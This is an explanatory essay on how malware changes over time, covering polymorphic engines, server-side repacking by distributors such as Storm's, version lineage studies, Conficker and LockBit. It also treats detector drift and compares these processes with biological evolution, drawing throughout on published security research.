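How much an engine helps a virus also depends on the defenders. Against a scanner with a good emulator, a polymorphic virus may do no better than a plain one. It may even do worse because, as Skulason notes, large numbers of do-nothing instructions look suspicious in themselves. Every copy of a virus carries the same engine, so improvements had to come from people writing new ones.

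### Trypanosomes

Some living parasites also inherit the ability to change their appearance. African trypanosomes, for example, are single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Millions of copies of one protein form a dense coat around each cell. The parasite has well over a thousand genes and gene fragments for alternative coats, but it normally uses only one at a time. The patient's immune system makes antibodies against the most common coat and kills most of the parasites that have it. A few parasites have already switched to another coat, and these multiply until the immune system makes antibodies against that coat too.

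A trypanosome's switching machinery is comparable to a polymorphic engine, since both pass unchanged from parent to offspring and keep producing new surfaces. But a trypanosome usually passes on its current coat too. Switching rates vary widely between strains. At one switch per thousand divisions, about 90 percent of lineages would still have their original coat after a hundred divisions (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

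Selection on a trypanosome's coat affects the next generation, because nearly all the daughters of a cell that escaped the antibodies will escape them too. But when a polymorphic virus draws a new key for every copy, the copies made by a survivor are as likely to be caught as those made by any other copy of the virus.

Trypanosomes also sometimes gain new coats by combining pieces of several coat genes into a new gene, which their descendants inherit. By contrast, the range of decryptors a polymorphic virus can produce is normally fixed once its author finishes the engine.

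## How quickly do distributors' servers produce new variants?

Antivirus researchers who catch a virus with a built-in polymorphic engine also get the engine. Many malware distributors avoid this with server-side polymorphism, which means keeping the engine on a server they control and sending out only the files it makes. Some have produced new files every few minutes this way, while others have kept the same file for weeks.

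### A master program and its wrappings

The operator keeps a master copy of the malicious program. A packer, a program that compresses or encrypts other programs, wraps the master in a new outer layer, and the server offers the resulting file for download, perhaps through a link in an email. Half an hour later, or as soon as someone has downloaded the file, the packer wraps the master again, producing a file with different bytes that contains the same program. Victims receive the packed file but not the packer. When a victim opens the file, its decryptor restores the program, which runs the same way in every variant.

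Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* explains that keeping the engine on the server puts it out of researchers' reach. Researchers who have an engine can use it to generate thousands of variants in a laboratory and check that a signature matches them all. Without it, they have only the files they have managed to download and can't be sure what the next one will look like. The operator can also replace the engine at any time, whereas an engine carried inside a virus stays the same once the virus has spread.

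Operators have also tried to stop people from collecting malware samples. The Register's *Storm Worm of a thousand faces* reported in August 2007 that some people who repeatedly downloaded the Storm malware had their internet connections flooded with traffic for days.

### Storm's files

Storm was one of the most successful pieces of malware of its time. It is usually called the "Storm worm", but Enright, Voelker and colleagues, in *Storm*, describe it as a hybrid of a worm, a Trojan and a bot (a program that carries out automated tasks for someone else). The Register described a Storm attack in which emails sent people to websites that told them to install a small program before logging in. The program's file changed about every 30 minutes. The article gives no method for this figure, though it quotes Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center, who had downloaded and examined one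 version.

*Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables* (Mathur and Kapoor, 2007) provides better evidence. Tibs was the packer that Storm's distributors used. Mathur and Kapoor, two McAfee researchers, monitored thousands of internet addresses that hosted Tibs-packed files and compared the files as they changed. They report in one place that the files changed about every 15 minutes and in another that they changed "a couple of times every hour". These figures and the press report agree to within a factor of two.

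They also found that different parts of the wrapping changed at very different speeds:

| What changed | How often |
|---|---|
| The encryption key | Every 15 to 30 minutes |
| The decryptor's code | Every couple of days |
| The method of decryption | Every week to more than a month |

The servers produced hundreds of different files a day, but the frequent changes affected only the key and the bytes encrypted with it. The program inside the wrapping changed occasionally. One signature taken from the decryptor could have matched all of a day's files, but it would have stopped working a day or two later, when the decryptor's code changed.

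Mathur and Kapoor collected 60 of the files over about a month and ran 26 scanners on each one as soon as they had downloaded it. For most scanners, the detection rate hardly changed within a day, even though the hashes were changing constantly. No scanner identified every file accurately. The 15-minute interval therefore measures the change that mattered least to a scanner with a good signature. The researchers could not tell how many of the slower changes were automatic and how many were made by hand.

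### The pay-per-install market

In the pay-per-install market, clients pay a service to put their programs on other people's computers. The service often pays affiliates to get into the computers and run a downloader, a small program that fetches the clients' programs. Around 2010, a thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most popular countries and $7 or $8 in the least popular. Clients usually wrapped their own programs, and the service wrapped the downloader.

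For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services with programs that imitated the downloaders' requests but did not run the files they received. For three of the services, they sent the requests through 15 countries. Between August 2010 and February 2011, they downloaded files 1,060,895 times but received only 9,153 distinct files, an average of about 116 downloads per file. They then ran the files in isolation and sorted them into families by the network traffic they produced.

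In August 2010, distributors repacked a family every 11 days on average. For the ten families that the researchers downloaded most often, excluding kits that many separate criminals used, the average was 6.5 days. The spread within those ten was wide:

| Family | Distinct files in August | Average days per file |
|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite (fake antivirus) | 100 | 0.37 |
| Hiloti (downloader) | 43 | 0.76 |
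| Rustock (spam) | 15 | 2.12 |
| Nuseek (fake clicks on advertisements) | 2 | 14.08 |
| Cluster D (purpose unknown) | 1 | 28.22 |

Five of the ten families averaged less than three days, and a few slow ones pulled the overall average up. The figure for Cluster D is a minimum because the researchers saw no second file before the month ended.

Zlob's own downloader was repacked the fastest. Other services repacked their downloaders periodically and told affiliates to switch to the new version, but Zlob had a web page where an affiliate could request a fresh file. The researchers requested the same affiliate's downloader 27 times in a row and received 27 different files, all working and exactly the same size. The server apparently made a file for each request, so the number of variants depended on how often people asked, and it makes little sense to give a repacking interval.

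### Drive-by downloads

A drive-by download installs malware through a flaw in the browser or one of its add-ons when someone visits a web page. For the MALICIA project, Nappa, Rafique and Caballero tracked 488 servers that distributed malware this way (*Driving in the Cloud*, 2013). For 11 months from March 2012, they tried to download a file from each live server about once an hour. They obtained 45,646 files, of which 10,600 were distinct.

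Excluding known kits and affiliate programs, they found that distributors repacked a family 5.4 times a day on average. They called this a sharp rise from 0.1 times a day in the August 2010 data. The comparison suggests that repacking became about fifty times faster in two years, but much of that difference may come from how the averages were calculated.

The 0.1 is one divided by the earlier 11-day average. An average of intervals gives most weight to slow families, while an average of rates gives most weight to fast ones. Suppose one family has ten new files a day and another has one every ten days. Their average interval is about five days, which works out at 0.2 files a day, but their average rate is about five files a day, about 25 times as high.

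The ten leading families from 2010 averaged about 0.6 new files a day each. Nappa and colleagues list 15 leading families that they had not marked as kits or affiliate programs, and these averaged 6.6 a day. But they suspected that the three fastest were also kits or affiliate programs. Without those three, the average falls to 3, about five times the 2010 average.

Even that may be too high, because the listed rates seem to be the number of files divided by the number of days on which a family appeared, which makes slow families look faster than they were. Two of the 15 families had only one file each in the whole study, so the researchers never saw them repacked, yet both are listed at one a day. The two studies also looked at different ways of distributing malware.

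The highest rate was 59.5 files a day, for a fake antivirus program called Winwebsec. Many affiliates distributed it, each with its own version, and on one day the researchers found versions for 108 affiliates on a single server. If all 108 had contributed equally, each affiliate's version would have changed about once every two days.

In an overlapping study, *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) collected more than 10,000 distinct files from drive-by downloads in the spring of 2012 and found only 32 malware families among them, an average of over 300 files per family.

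### Evidence from after 2020

The repacking intervals above are more than ten years old, and newer research has focused more on how files differ than on how often they change. In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues compared 66,160 Windows files from 743 families, most of them collected in 2021 and 2022. They divided each file into 12 parts, such as its headers, main code and icons, and counted a part as shared by a family if it was identical in at least three quarters of the file pairs they compared. About two thirds of the families had no shared parts.

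When the researchers used a fuzzy hash, which allows small differences, only about 20 families had nothing in common. They thought this method was too lenient for small parts, where a few changed bytes can matter. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that many differences within families were small.

Some apparent variants were incomplete copies of a file rather than new files made by the attacker. Files can lose their ends during collection, for example when some of the network traffic is missing. About 3.6 percent of the files the researchers first gathered were incomplete, and 80 of the incomplete files in the Spybot family were the same original file cut off at different points. Vitale and colleagues removed such files before making their comparisons.

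Attackers still repack their malware. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the FatDuke malware family, whose operators regularly repacked it. In *Cloud-Based Malware Delivery*, Bukhteyev and Olshtein (2023) found that no scanner on VirusTotal detected new samples of GuLoader, which downloads other malware in encrypted form. Neither source gives a repacking interval, so today's servers could repack much faster or slower than Storm's did.

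### Why some operators repack within minutes and others after weeks

Repacking takes very few resources once the packer is set up, and Zlob could evidently do it for every request. An operator whose file is recognised loses money, because affiliates are paid only for confirmed installations and clients want their programs to keep running. Operators therefore have good reason to replace a file by the time scanners recognise it, but less reason to do so earlier.

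Estimates of how long antivirus programs take to recognize a new variant range from hours to a week. Fourteen of 32 antivirus programs detected Ullrich's version of Storm when it was first scanned, and many of the others added detection later the same day. Check Point Research's *Threat Actors Migrating to the Cloud* suggests that a working signature may take a day or a week, depending on how soon a researcher looks at the file.

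The antivirus company Panda reported that 52 percent of new threats circulated for less than 24 hours (Hines, 2009, *Attack Variants Living Shorter Shelf-Lives*). Panda's technical director said that companies analysing files by hand were too slow to protect their customers in that time. Panda competed with those companies, but its figure is consistent with the other reports.

A simple model shows how the delay affects repacking. Suppose that victims download files at a steady rate, that scanners recognise each wrapping D days after it appears, and that the operator replaces it every R days. If R is greater than D, the share of downloads that scanners fail to recognise is

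D / R

If R is equal to D or smaller, the share is 100 percent. Here are the results for delays of a day and a week:

| Operator repacks every | Missed if D is 1 day | Missed if D is 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 2 days | 50% | 100% |
| 11 days | 9% | 64% |

With a delay of one day, an operator who repacks daily does as well as one who repacks every half hour. The model therefore explains Hiloti, which changed a little more than once a day, but not Storm. One likely explanation for Storm is that defenders can block a hash much faster than they can write a signature, because antivirus products can look up hashes in a central service. If defenders take 20 minutes to block a hash, an operator who changes the key every 15 minutes stays ahead.

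Storm's slower changes fit the signature delay better. The decryptor's code changed every couple of days, about as long as analysts might need to write a signature and send it to customers. Mathur and Kapoor did not show that the operators timed the changes to stay ahead of signatures, and a regular schedule unrelated to signatures could produce the same pattern.

Slow repacking is harder to explain because it could have several causes. Analysts may have ignored some families for weeks, so D was large and the operators had no need to hurry. Other operators may have wanted only a short burst of installations. Caballero and colleagues took the repacking rate as a sign of how worried distributors were about signatures. By that interpretation, some distributors may not have cared about signatures at all.

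Signatures based on behaviour can keep working after a program has been repacked many times. The same researchers wrote signatures for the network traffic of the programs they had downloaded in August 2010. These matched 92 percent of August's downloads, 86 percent of September's and 77 percent of October's. Some of the decline came from new clients with different programs. When each distinct file was counted once, the signatures matched only 36 percent of August's files, although one unidentified program that its owner repacked often could account for many of the failures.

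### A star-shaped family tree

A server that issues a new file every 30 minutes issues 48 a day and 17,520 a year. If each file were made from the one before, the last would be 17,519 generations from the first. But the packer starts from the master each time, so the family tree looks like this:

```
master program
 ├── file 1         (1 January, 00:00)
 ├── file 2         (1 January, 00:30)
 ├── file 3         (1 January, 01:00)
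 │    ...
 └── file 17,520    (31 December, 23:30)
```

Biologists call a tree with this shape a star, because all the branches start from the same point. Every file is one generation from the master. If the server produced a new file every minute, it would issue 525,600 a year, but the tree would still be one generation deep.

Vaccine makers use the same arrangement on purpose. They keep a frozen master stock of a weakened virus and grow each batch within a few generations of it. If they grew each batch from the previous one, mutations could build up until the vaccine was no longer safe or effective.

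Storm's tree was slightly deeper, because the operators altered the wrapping at several levels. If they made each new decryptor by modifying the last one, the rate of one every two days would have produced a line of about 180 decryptors in a year. The operators would have made the entire line on their own machines, and the files on victims' computers contributed nothing to it.

An infected computer could still help to infect others, because Storm's programs could send spam. A recipient who followed a link in one of those emails would have downloaded whatever file the server was offering at the time. That file would have had the server's latest wrapping and inherited nothing from the wrapping of the file on the computer that sent the email. Some files packed with Tibs, however, were worms or mass mailers. If one of those sent out its own file, the copies inherited its wrapping and the tree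 continued below it.

Some evidence suggests that the programs inside the wrappings don't change gradually either. *On temporal population drift in malware families* removed the packing from samples of six families, ordered them by the dates recorded in the files, and compared the instructions in each sample with those in an early one. The samples lay in flat, separate bands of similarity, whereas small changes building up from sample to sample would have made the similarity fall steadily. This would be expected if operators kept reissuing a few master programs, though the paper also suggests that each family may contain branches that evolve independently. The recorded dates are not fully reliable, because a malware author can set them to anything.

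### What operators select

Operators do much of the selection among variants before they infect anyone. Pay-per-install services test a newly wrapped downloader against antivirus products and release it only if it goes undetected. They tell affiliates and clients not to use free scanning websites for these tests, because those sites often share files with antivirus companies.

Suppose an operator makes 100 wrappings, finds that scanners recognise 60 of them, and releases the other 40. This is strong selection, and the released files are much better at avoiding detection than the average wrapping. But the operator will make the next 100 from the master, not from the 40 released files. If neither the packer nor the scanners have changed, the scanners will recognise about 60 of the new wrappings too. As with the random keys of a polymorphic virus, heritability is zero, so the response to selection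 is also zero.

The operator can do better by learning from the results. If most of the 40 successful files had been made with one particular setting, the operator could use that setting for the whole next batch. The improvement would last because it would be stored in the packer, and later improvements could build on it. How fast this happens depends on how often operators revise their packers. For Storm, that was somewhere between every couple of days and every month or more, even though its files changed every 15 to 30 minutes.

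A faulty wrapping likewise damages a file but not its source. About 8 percent of the files that Caballero and colleagues downloaded in August 2010 produced no network traffic. They checked 243 distinct files from this group by hand, and all were corrupt and would not run. When a self-copying virus makes a corrupt copy, that copy has no descendants. Files from a server usually have no descendants even when they work, so the operator loses some installations to a corrupt file, but later files are unaffected. Nappa and colleagues once saw 13 servers distribute a single file that did not work. The operation ended the same day, apparently because the owners had noticed the mistake.

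## How quickly do malware families change what they do?

The programs inside the wrappings change too, because malware authors fix bugs, add features and respond to defenders. Some authors release a new version within days of the last, while others take years. To measure the pace, researchers first have to identify which files contain different programs, since two files with different hashes may contain the same program.

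### Separating versions from wrappings

Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, developed a method for analysing malware when neither the source code nor the packer is available. Their tool runs each sample until it has unpacked itself, then saves the program from memory. It divides the recovered code into functions (stretches of code that each do one job), removes padding and puts the instructions in a standard form. It then computes a hash for each function, so superficial changes to the code don't affect the hash.

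If two samples contain the same set of functions, the researchers count them as one version, even if the files look nothing alike. If one sample has an extra function, lacks one or has an altered one, they count it as a different version. Applied to 7,793 samples from ten families, the method found 293 versions, or about one for every 27 files. The families differed enormously:

| Family | Samples | Versions |
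|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 4,000 | 6 |
| Sytro | 1,354 | 6 |
| Loring | 216 | 2 |
| Urelas | 206 | 123 |
| Picsys | 131 | 3 |

The number of versions a tool counts depends heavily on which differences it ignores. When the researchers hashed Allaple's functions without first removing superficial differences, they got 311 versions instead of six. They trusted the lower figure more because they had tested both methods on 13 ordinary open-source programs with public release histories. The method that ignores superficial differences found the right number of versions for all 13, and the other method did so for at most ten.

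A new version in this sense may involve only a very small change. Adding one check to prevent a crash alters a function, so the program counts as new even though its victims would notice no difference. The researchers could also count one version twice if its author had compiled it (translated it from source code into machine code) in two different ways, though they thought this was rare.

### Putting the versions in order

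Security companies don't necessarily receive versions in the order in which the authors wrote them. To recover the order, researchers compare the versions' contents, on the assumption that versions close together in time have more in common. Jang, Woo and Brumley (2013), in *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, measured the distance between two programs by counting the features that only one of them has:

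d(A, B) = |A \ B| + |B \ A|

Here A \ B means the features in A that are missing from B, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Suppose a program has three versions. X can copy itself and send email, Y can also hide its files, and Z can do all this and steal passwords. The distance is 1 from X to Y, 1 from Y to Z and 2 from X to Z, so Y belongs in the middle.

The distances are the same in both directions, so they can't be used to determine whether the order was X, Y, Z or Z, Y, X. Jang and colleagues therefore took the version with the least code as the first, since programs usually grow. This picked the right starting point in all seven groups of malware that had developed in a straight line. But it can fail if an author removes a large feature. The researchers' tool also misplaced some versions of ordinary programs when the programmers had undone earlier changes.

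The researchers tested the tool on 114 malware samples whose true history was known from a US military research programme. It was 97.8 percent accurate on average for straight lines of development, but only 72 percent for histories with branches, some of which later merged. Accuracy on the branching histories rose to 86–92 percent when they supplied the real dates.

Malware families often branch. Of the ten families that Haq and colleagues studied, only three had developed in a single line. Three others had versions with more than one parent, because their developers had combined code from separate branches. A conventional evolutionary tree can't show this, since it gives each version one parent.

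Researchers now build such trees on a much larger scale. Amalan (2024), in *Malware Evolution*, used machine learning to compare 103,883 samples and connect 538 families, and checked the trees partly against the dates in VirusTotal's records. Measuring speed requires dates, because a lineage without them gives the order of changes but not the time between them.

### Watching malware update itself

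Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues (2012), in *Lines of Malicious Code*, obtained dates by letting malware update itself under observation. They chose 16 samples from 11 families, all of which could download newer versions. Between September 2011 and April 2012, they ran each sample in a sandbox for about 15 minutes roughly once a day. They saved the changes the malware had made to the computer at the end of each run and restored them before the next, so the malware behaved as if it were on one infected computer that someone kept restarting.

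Because the researchers followed the updates from one operator's server, they could be fairly sure that each new version had replaced the one before. This is harder to establish with samples of a family collected from many places. Different criminals may have made their own versions of the same program, and two parallel branches can then look like one changing line.

They recovered the unpacked program from memory and divided it into basic blocks, short runs of instructions that the processor always carries out from start to finish. They then compared the way these blocks were connected, which often stays the same when an author makes superficial changes. Their measure of similarity was the number of shared blocks divided by the total number of shared, added and removed blocks. Here are five of the families:

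| Family | Days observed | Different files | Average days a file was in use | Code shared between consecutive versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llac | 32 | 82 | 1.5 | 73% |
| GenericTrojan | 76 | 55 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gamarue | 78 | 19 | 8.5 | 75% |
| Kelihos | 56 | 8 | 21 | 89% |
| Banload | 87 | 3 | 29 | 95% |

The days in use are the time between a file's first and last sightings, not the interval between functional changes. Some new files were only repacked copies, and one sample could have several files in use at once. Llac, for example, produced 82 files in 32 days.

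Most updates were small, and most of the new code arrived in a few large bursts. One update to Llac added about 50,000 new basic blocks. Small updates could also add up, and by the end of the study the Gamarue sample and one of the six ZeuS samples were very different from their starting versions. If an author replaced a random tenth of a program in every update, about 35 percent of the original would remain after ten updates (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but 90 percent would remain if the author rewrote the same tenth each time. Consecutive versions would be equally similar in both cases, so we also need to compare each version with the first.

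The researchers also estimated how many lines of source code the programmers had written. For ZeuS, they used its leaked source code as a guide and estimated an average of 140 to 280 new lines per update, with peaks of up to 9,000. For the other families, they estimated 100 to 300 lines. The estimate for the other families is hard to reconcile with their data, because dividing the average number of new blocks by the conversion ratio they say they used gives roughly 4 to 100 lines.

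Lindorfer and colleagues tracked which parts of a program changed by writing rules to recognise 31 behaviours, such as sending spam or turning off a firewall, and tracing each behaviour to the functions responsible. In Gamarue, the code for downloading files hardly ever changed, while the code for contacting websites and for hiding items in the Windows start menu changed often. One ZeuS sample changed very little overall, so a single similarity score for the whole program would not have shown the substantial change to its network connection code near the end of the study.

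These traces covered only part of each program's code, from about 2 percent in OnlineGames to 32 percent in Cycbot, because malware does not use all its features in every run. A spam program, for example, sends no spam until its operator tells it to.

Antivirus detection seems to have prompted some of the updates. The researchers scanned every file with 43 antivirus engines and found that Kelihos's operators tended to release a new file soon after many engines had begun to detect the old one. The study probably overstates how fast malware changes in general, because its figures describe malware that someone was actively maintaining. The researchers discarded samples that did not update and stopped following any sample that had lost contact with its server for more than two weeks.

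### Conficker and its opponents

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, starting in late 2008. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, counts it among the last and worst of the great worm epidemics. Its authors released five versions in less than five months, and many of their changes answered something that defenders had done. The letters below are Microsoft's:

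| Version | Discovered | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Spread through a flaw in a Windows network service |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Also spread through weak passwords and USB drives, and blocked access to security websites |
| C | 20 February 2009 | Gained another way to receive updates |
| D | 4 March 2009 | Used far more internet addresses and exchanged updates between infected machines, but no longer spread |
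| E | 7 April 2009 | Spread again and installed spam software and a fake antivirus program |

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, four weeks before anyone discovered version A. The worm could still infect the many computers that lacked the patch, but their number was bound to fall. Version B's new routes did not depend on the flaw, so it could also infect patched computers that had weak passwords or were connected to an infected USB drive.

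Defenders then tried to block the worm's updates. Each day, every copy of versions A and B calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for updates. The worm's authors needed to register only one of these addresses to reach it. Defenders worked out how the worm made its lists, calculated the addresses in advance and began registering them first. On 12 February 2009 Microsoft announced that it was working with a coalition of security companies and internet organisations to do this, and it offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors.

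Version C appeared eight days later and version D twelve days after that. From 1 April, version D generated 50,000 addresses a day across about 110 national and other top-level domains, so defenders needed the cooperation of registries around the world. Each copy tried only 500 of the addresses, so it had a 1 percent chance of trying any particular address on a given day. The worm's developers compensated by letting infected machines pass updates directly to each other. They seem to have made these changes because defenders were taking their addresses.

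Version E had a different purpose. It installed programs that could earn money and was designed to delete itself on 3 May 2009, leaving version D behind.

New versions appeared every 34 days on average, at intervals of 12 to 53 days. These intervals don't measure the worm's generation time, which is how long a copy takes to infect another machine. Version B appeared 38 days after version A. If the generation time averaged one day, 38 generations would have passed in that period, all with the same working code. If it averaged one hour, 912 would have passed. Writing version B would have taken just as long in either case.

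Version D is an even clearer case, because it could not infect new machines and was instead installed as an update on computers that already had Conficker. Unlike a favourable mutation, which needs many generations to spread through a population, an update needs none, because any copy that can reach the server or another updated machine can receive it, whatever its ancestry.

### LockBit's six years

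LockBit is a family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. The gang behind it develops the program and lets other criminals, called affiliates, use it in return for a share of the ransoms. Its main versions appeared much further apart than Conficker's:

| Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | First version | Known at the time as ABCD, after the ending it gave to encrypted files |
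| June 2021 | 2.0 | Came with a tool for stealing files before encrypting them |
| Mid-2022 | 3.0 | Closely resembled a rival program called BlackMatter |
| January 2023 | Green | Used code from another rival, Conti |
| February 2025 | 4.0 | Followed a police operation against the gang |
| September 2025 | 5.0 | Attacked Windows, Linux and VMware servers, and was harder to analyse |

From the first version to 5.0, the average interval between numbered versions was 18 months, about 16 times as long as Conficker's. The gang made smaller changes in between, such as adding a Linux version in October 2021, so the average measures only how often it announced a major release.

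Competition explains some of the changes. Threatening to publish stolen files had become a common way to pressure victims who could restore their data from backups, and the tool supplied with LockBit 2.0 helped affiliates do this. BlackMatter's operators announced in November 2021 that they were closing, which left its programmers and code available to others. Someone leaked Conti's source code in early 2022, and less than a year later LockBit was offering affiliates a version built from it.

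The longest gap between releases, about two years, includes the largest attack on the gang. In February 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the gang's servers and website, and found that it had been working on a replacement for its ransomware. The gang was back online within days, but version 4.0 did not appear until a year later. The police operation may have delayed the release or forced the gang to rewrite more of the program. In May 2025 someone broke into the gang's website for affiliates and published its database, and version 5.0 followed four months later.

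The name LockBit covers several lines of descent. LockBit Green inherited much of its code from Conti, so treating it as a mutated copy of LockBit 3.0 would badly misstate how fast the code had changed. In September 2022, someone leaked the tool for building LockBit 3.0, and criminals with no connection to the gang began making their own copies.

### Code that survives its malware

Code from Storm, the malware whose wrapping changed every 15 to 30 minutes, reappeared in a new program after Storm's network of infected computers declined in late 2008. In *A Breeze of Storm*, published on 28 April 2010, Leder (2010) reported that he and other members of the Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, had taken apart a sample of the new program. About two thirds of its functions were copies of functions in the last version of Storm.

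The new program also kept the name of Storm's configuration file and Storm's misspelling of "Windows" as "Windoss" when it identified itself to servers. Two people are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently, which is why scholars also use shared mistakes to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from. Storm's source code had never been public, so Leder concluded that the same team had written the new version or had sold the code.

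The biggest change was in how the operators sent their instructions. Computers infected with Storm had passed commands to each other, and the code for this made up a large part of Storm's more than 800 functions. The new program had none of that code and contacted a web server instead. Leder and his colleagues had earlier worked out how to take over Storm through its peer-to-peer network, and he wondered whether this was why the developers had abandoned that network.

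Around 18 months passed between Storm's decline and the new sample. During that time the code needed no infected computers, since its authors could keep it on their own machines. The new sample's parent was a set of source files, so it was unaffected by how many times Storm had copied its files in the meantime.

Malware authors also take code from unrelated malware. According to 3OHA, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero compared the source code of 456 malware samples from 428 families, written between 1975 and 2016. The largest piece of shared code was a 22,709-line packer, which they found in both the Cairuh worm and a program called Hexbot. Dopebot and the Sasser worm contained the same code for exploiting a Windows flaw, and Rbot and LoexBot shared a list of common passwords. A new family can therefore start with parts that other people have already tested.

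### Four decades of growth

The same study covers the longest period. Until the mid-1990s, viruses and early worms rarely had more than 1,000 lines of source code. Zeus, which the study dates to 2007, had 61,752, and SpyNet, from 2014, had 179,682. The researchers estimated that most samples from the 1990s took about one person-month of work, those from the mid-2000s took 10 to 20, and a few of the latest took hundreds.

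According to 3OHA, size and effort both grew nearly tenfold per decade. But it also gives the growth in effort as 11 percent a year, doubling every six and a half years, which is only about threefold per decade. The examples fit the higher rate better, though the largest projects may have raised that rate.

The estimated time from start to finish grew more slowly, from two or three months in the 1990s to between seven and ten months in later years, because larger teams can share the work. These estimates are calculated from program size and cover writing a whole program, not updating one.

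The figures show that people were building larger malicious projects, which we would expect as crime became more profitable and programming tools improved. They do not show evolution within a lineage; SpyNet, for example, is not a descendant of a 1990s virus. Many of the later projects include software for the criminals' own servers as well as the program that infects victims. The sample is limited to malware with published or leaked source code.

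### What a failing detector measures

Another way to estimate how quickly malware changes is to train a machine-learning detector on old samples and count how many newer ones it misses. The detector uses combinations of features to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. If its results get worse every month, malware must have changed in ways that affect detection.

The difficulty is that the mix of families changes along with the families themselves. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of the samples from family A and 50 percent from family B. In January, A supplies 80 percent of all samples and B the other 20 percent. By July the shares have reversed:

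| Month | Share from A | Share from B | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| July | 20% | 80% | 59% |

The detector's results have fallen by 27 percentage points, although neither program has changed at all. In general, let pᵢ be a family's share of the samples and aᵢ the proportion of that family the detector recognises, and let p′ᵢ and a′ᵢ be the later values. The change in overall detection is

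Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ + Σ p′ᵢ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)

The first sum comes from the changing mix of families, and the second from changes within families. In the example, the first sum is −27 points and the second is zero. Only the second could measure how fast families change, and even it would count repacking as change if the detector relies on a file's appearance.

The network signatures that Caballero and colleagues wrote in August 2010 had this problem too, because some of the signatures' decline came from new clients with different programs.

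Over longer periods, the dominant type of malware can change. Smith counted 8,530 families and major variants that appeared between 1986 and 2013. Viruses dominated until about 1996, when macro viruses, which infect documents such as Word files, began to spread. Macro viruses had almost disappeared ten years later, after Microsoft made Office ask users before running macros. By 2013, Trojans made up 87 percent of the malware that Symantec detected, viruses 9 percent and worms 4 percent.

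Smith measured the variety of types with an index from ecology:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives N, the number of equally common types that would be as varied as the actual mix. If viruses, macro viruses, worms and Trojans each made up a quarter of all malware, N would be 4. With Symantec's shares for 2013, it is about 1.6. A detector trained in 2000, when the types were much more evenly mixed, would have faced a very different population in 2013 even if every surviving family had stayed the same.

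### Families that stopped changing

Some families changed little. Allaple and Virut both date from 2006 and were still among the most numerous families in one day's files from 2015 that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues examined. Haq and colleagues found only six versions among their 4,000 Allaple samples, and one version accounted for 2,742 of them. Allaple could keep copying itself even after an Estonian court sent its author to prison in 2010.

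Conficker also lasted long after its authors had stopped updating it. In October 2012, three and a half years after version E appeared, Virus Bulletin still attributed 3.58 percent of the malware in its monthly table to Conficker, and 1.06 percent to Virut. Many computers were unpatched or had weak passwords, so the old ways of spreading still worked.

A lack of variation in behaviour is enough to explain why the worms did not change. Allaple's engine alters only the wrapping, so selection has almost no differences in behaviour to act on. If everyone had suddenly closed the flaws Allaple used, it would not have begun exploiting new ones, however many generations it went through. In biology, by contrast, a species may keep the same form for millions of years because selection removes most of the mutants that depart from it.

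### Programmers set the pace

Smith wrote in 2014 that people had designed all the new variants found by then. He did not count copies made by polymorphic and metamorphic engines, comparing their changes to silent mutations, which alter a gene but not the protein it makes. Designing new behaviour was paid work, and an add-on that let malware attack one particular bank's customers could be worth $2,000. Lindorfer and colleagues cite advertisements on Russian forums that offered programmers $2,000 to $5,000 a month to write packers that antivirus products did not yet detect.

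The changes in new versions largely meet the four tests we set out at the start. A new version differs from the last, often behaves differently, and may survive better. Later versions usually inherit the change because programmers build them from the same source code. But this inheritance happens on the programmers' computers, as they turn one version of the source code into the next. When a worm spreads, it copies the version it already has, and a Trojan doesn't copy itself at all.

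People in the software business often call a major release a new generation. In that sense, Conficker's generations lasted about a month and LockBit's about 18 months. Neither figure should be used as the generation time of a self-copying program, because the developers decide when to release a version. If *E. coli* divided twice as fast, it would produce about twice as many mutations a day, but if Conficker had copied itself twice as fast, its developers would still have had to write version B, unless the worm's own copying errors could have produced something useful first.

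## Has malware ever evolved without its authors?

Accidents have altered malware many times, and some altered copies passed the change on when they replicated. A few were also harder to detect. But no well-documented accident gave malware an ability that no programmer had written.

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, compared viruses with a list of properties that living things share. He found that viruses reproduce and carry a description of themselves, but that none of them evolved in the usual sense. Some viruses already had more than a dozen variants, which differed by anything from two or three instructions to major changes in how they spread, but he attributed these variants to programmers. He thought that a virus able to evolve would probably be bigger than the operating system it ran on, and might therefore not run on enough computers to evolve.

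### What malware lacks

Iliopoulos and colleagues argued at the 2008 Virus Bulletin conference that malware already meets most of the conditions for evolution, because it copies itself and antivirus products remove some copies and miss others. But it lacks functional variation, because polymorphic and metamorphic engines change only a program's appearance.

Suppose a computer virus has a million copies that look different but behave the same. A signature for that behaviour would remove them all. If one copy in ten thousand behaved differently enough to escape, 100 copies would survive, and the next million would descend from those. Biological viruses often survive new drugs this way.

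Iliopoulos and colleagues predicted that if malware could vary its own behaviour, behavioural detection would quickly become ineffective. They expected the surviving variants to resemble ordinary software, because antivirus companies try hard not to block harmless programs. But they also thought that evolution might produce mostly harmless forms, as it often does in biology, or that the variants might share some feature that defenders could learn to detect. Behavioural detection still works, but this does not count against the prediction, which applies only if malware can vary its own behaviour.

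### How much random change can a program survive?

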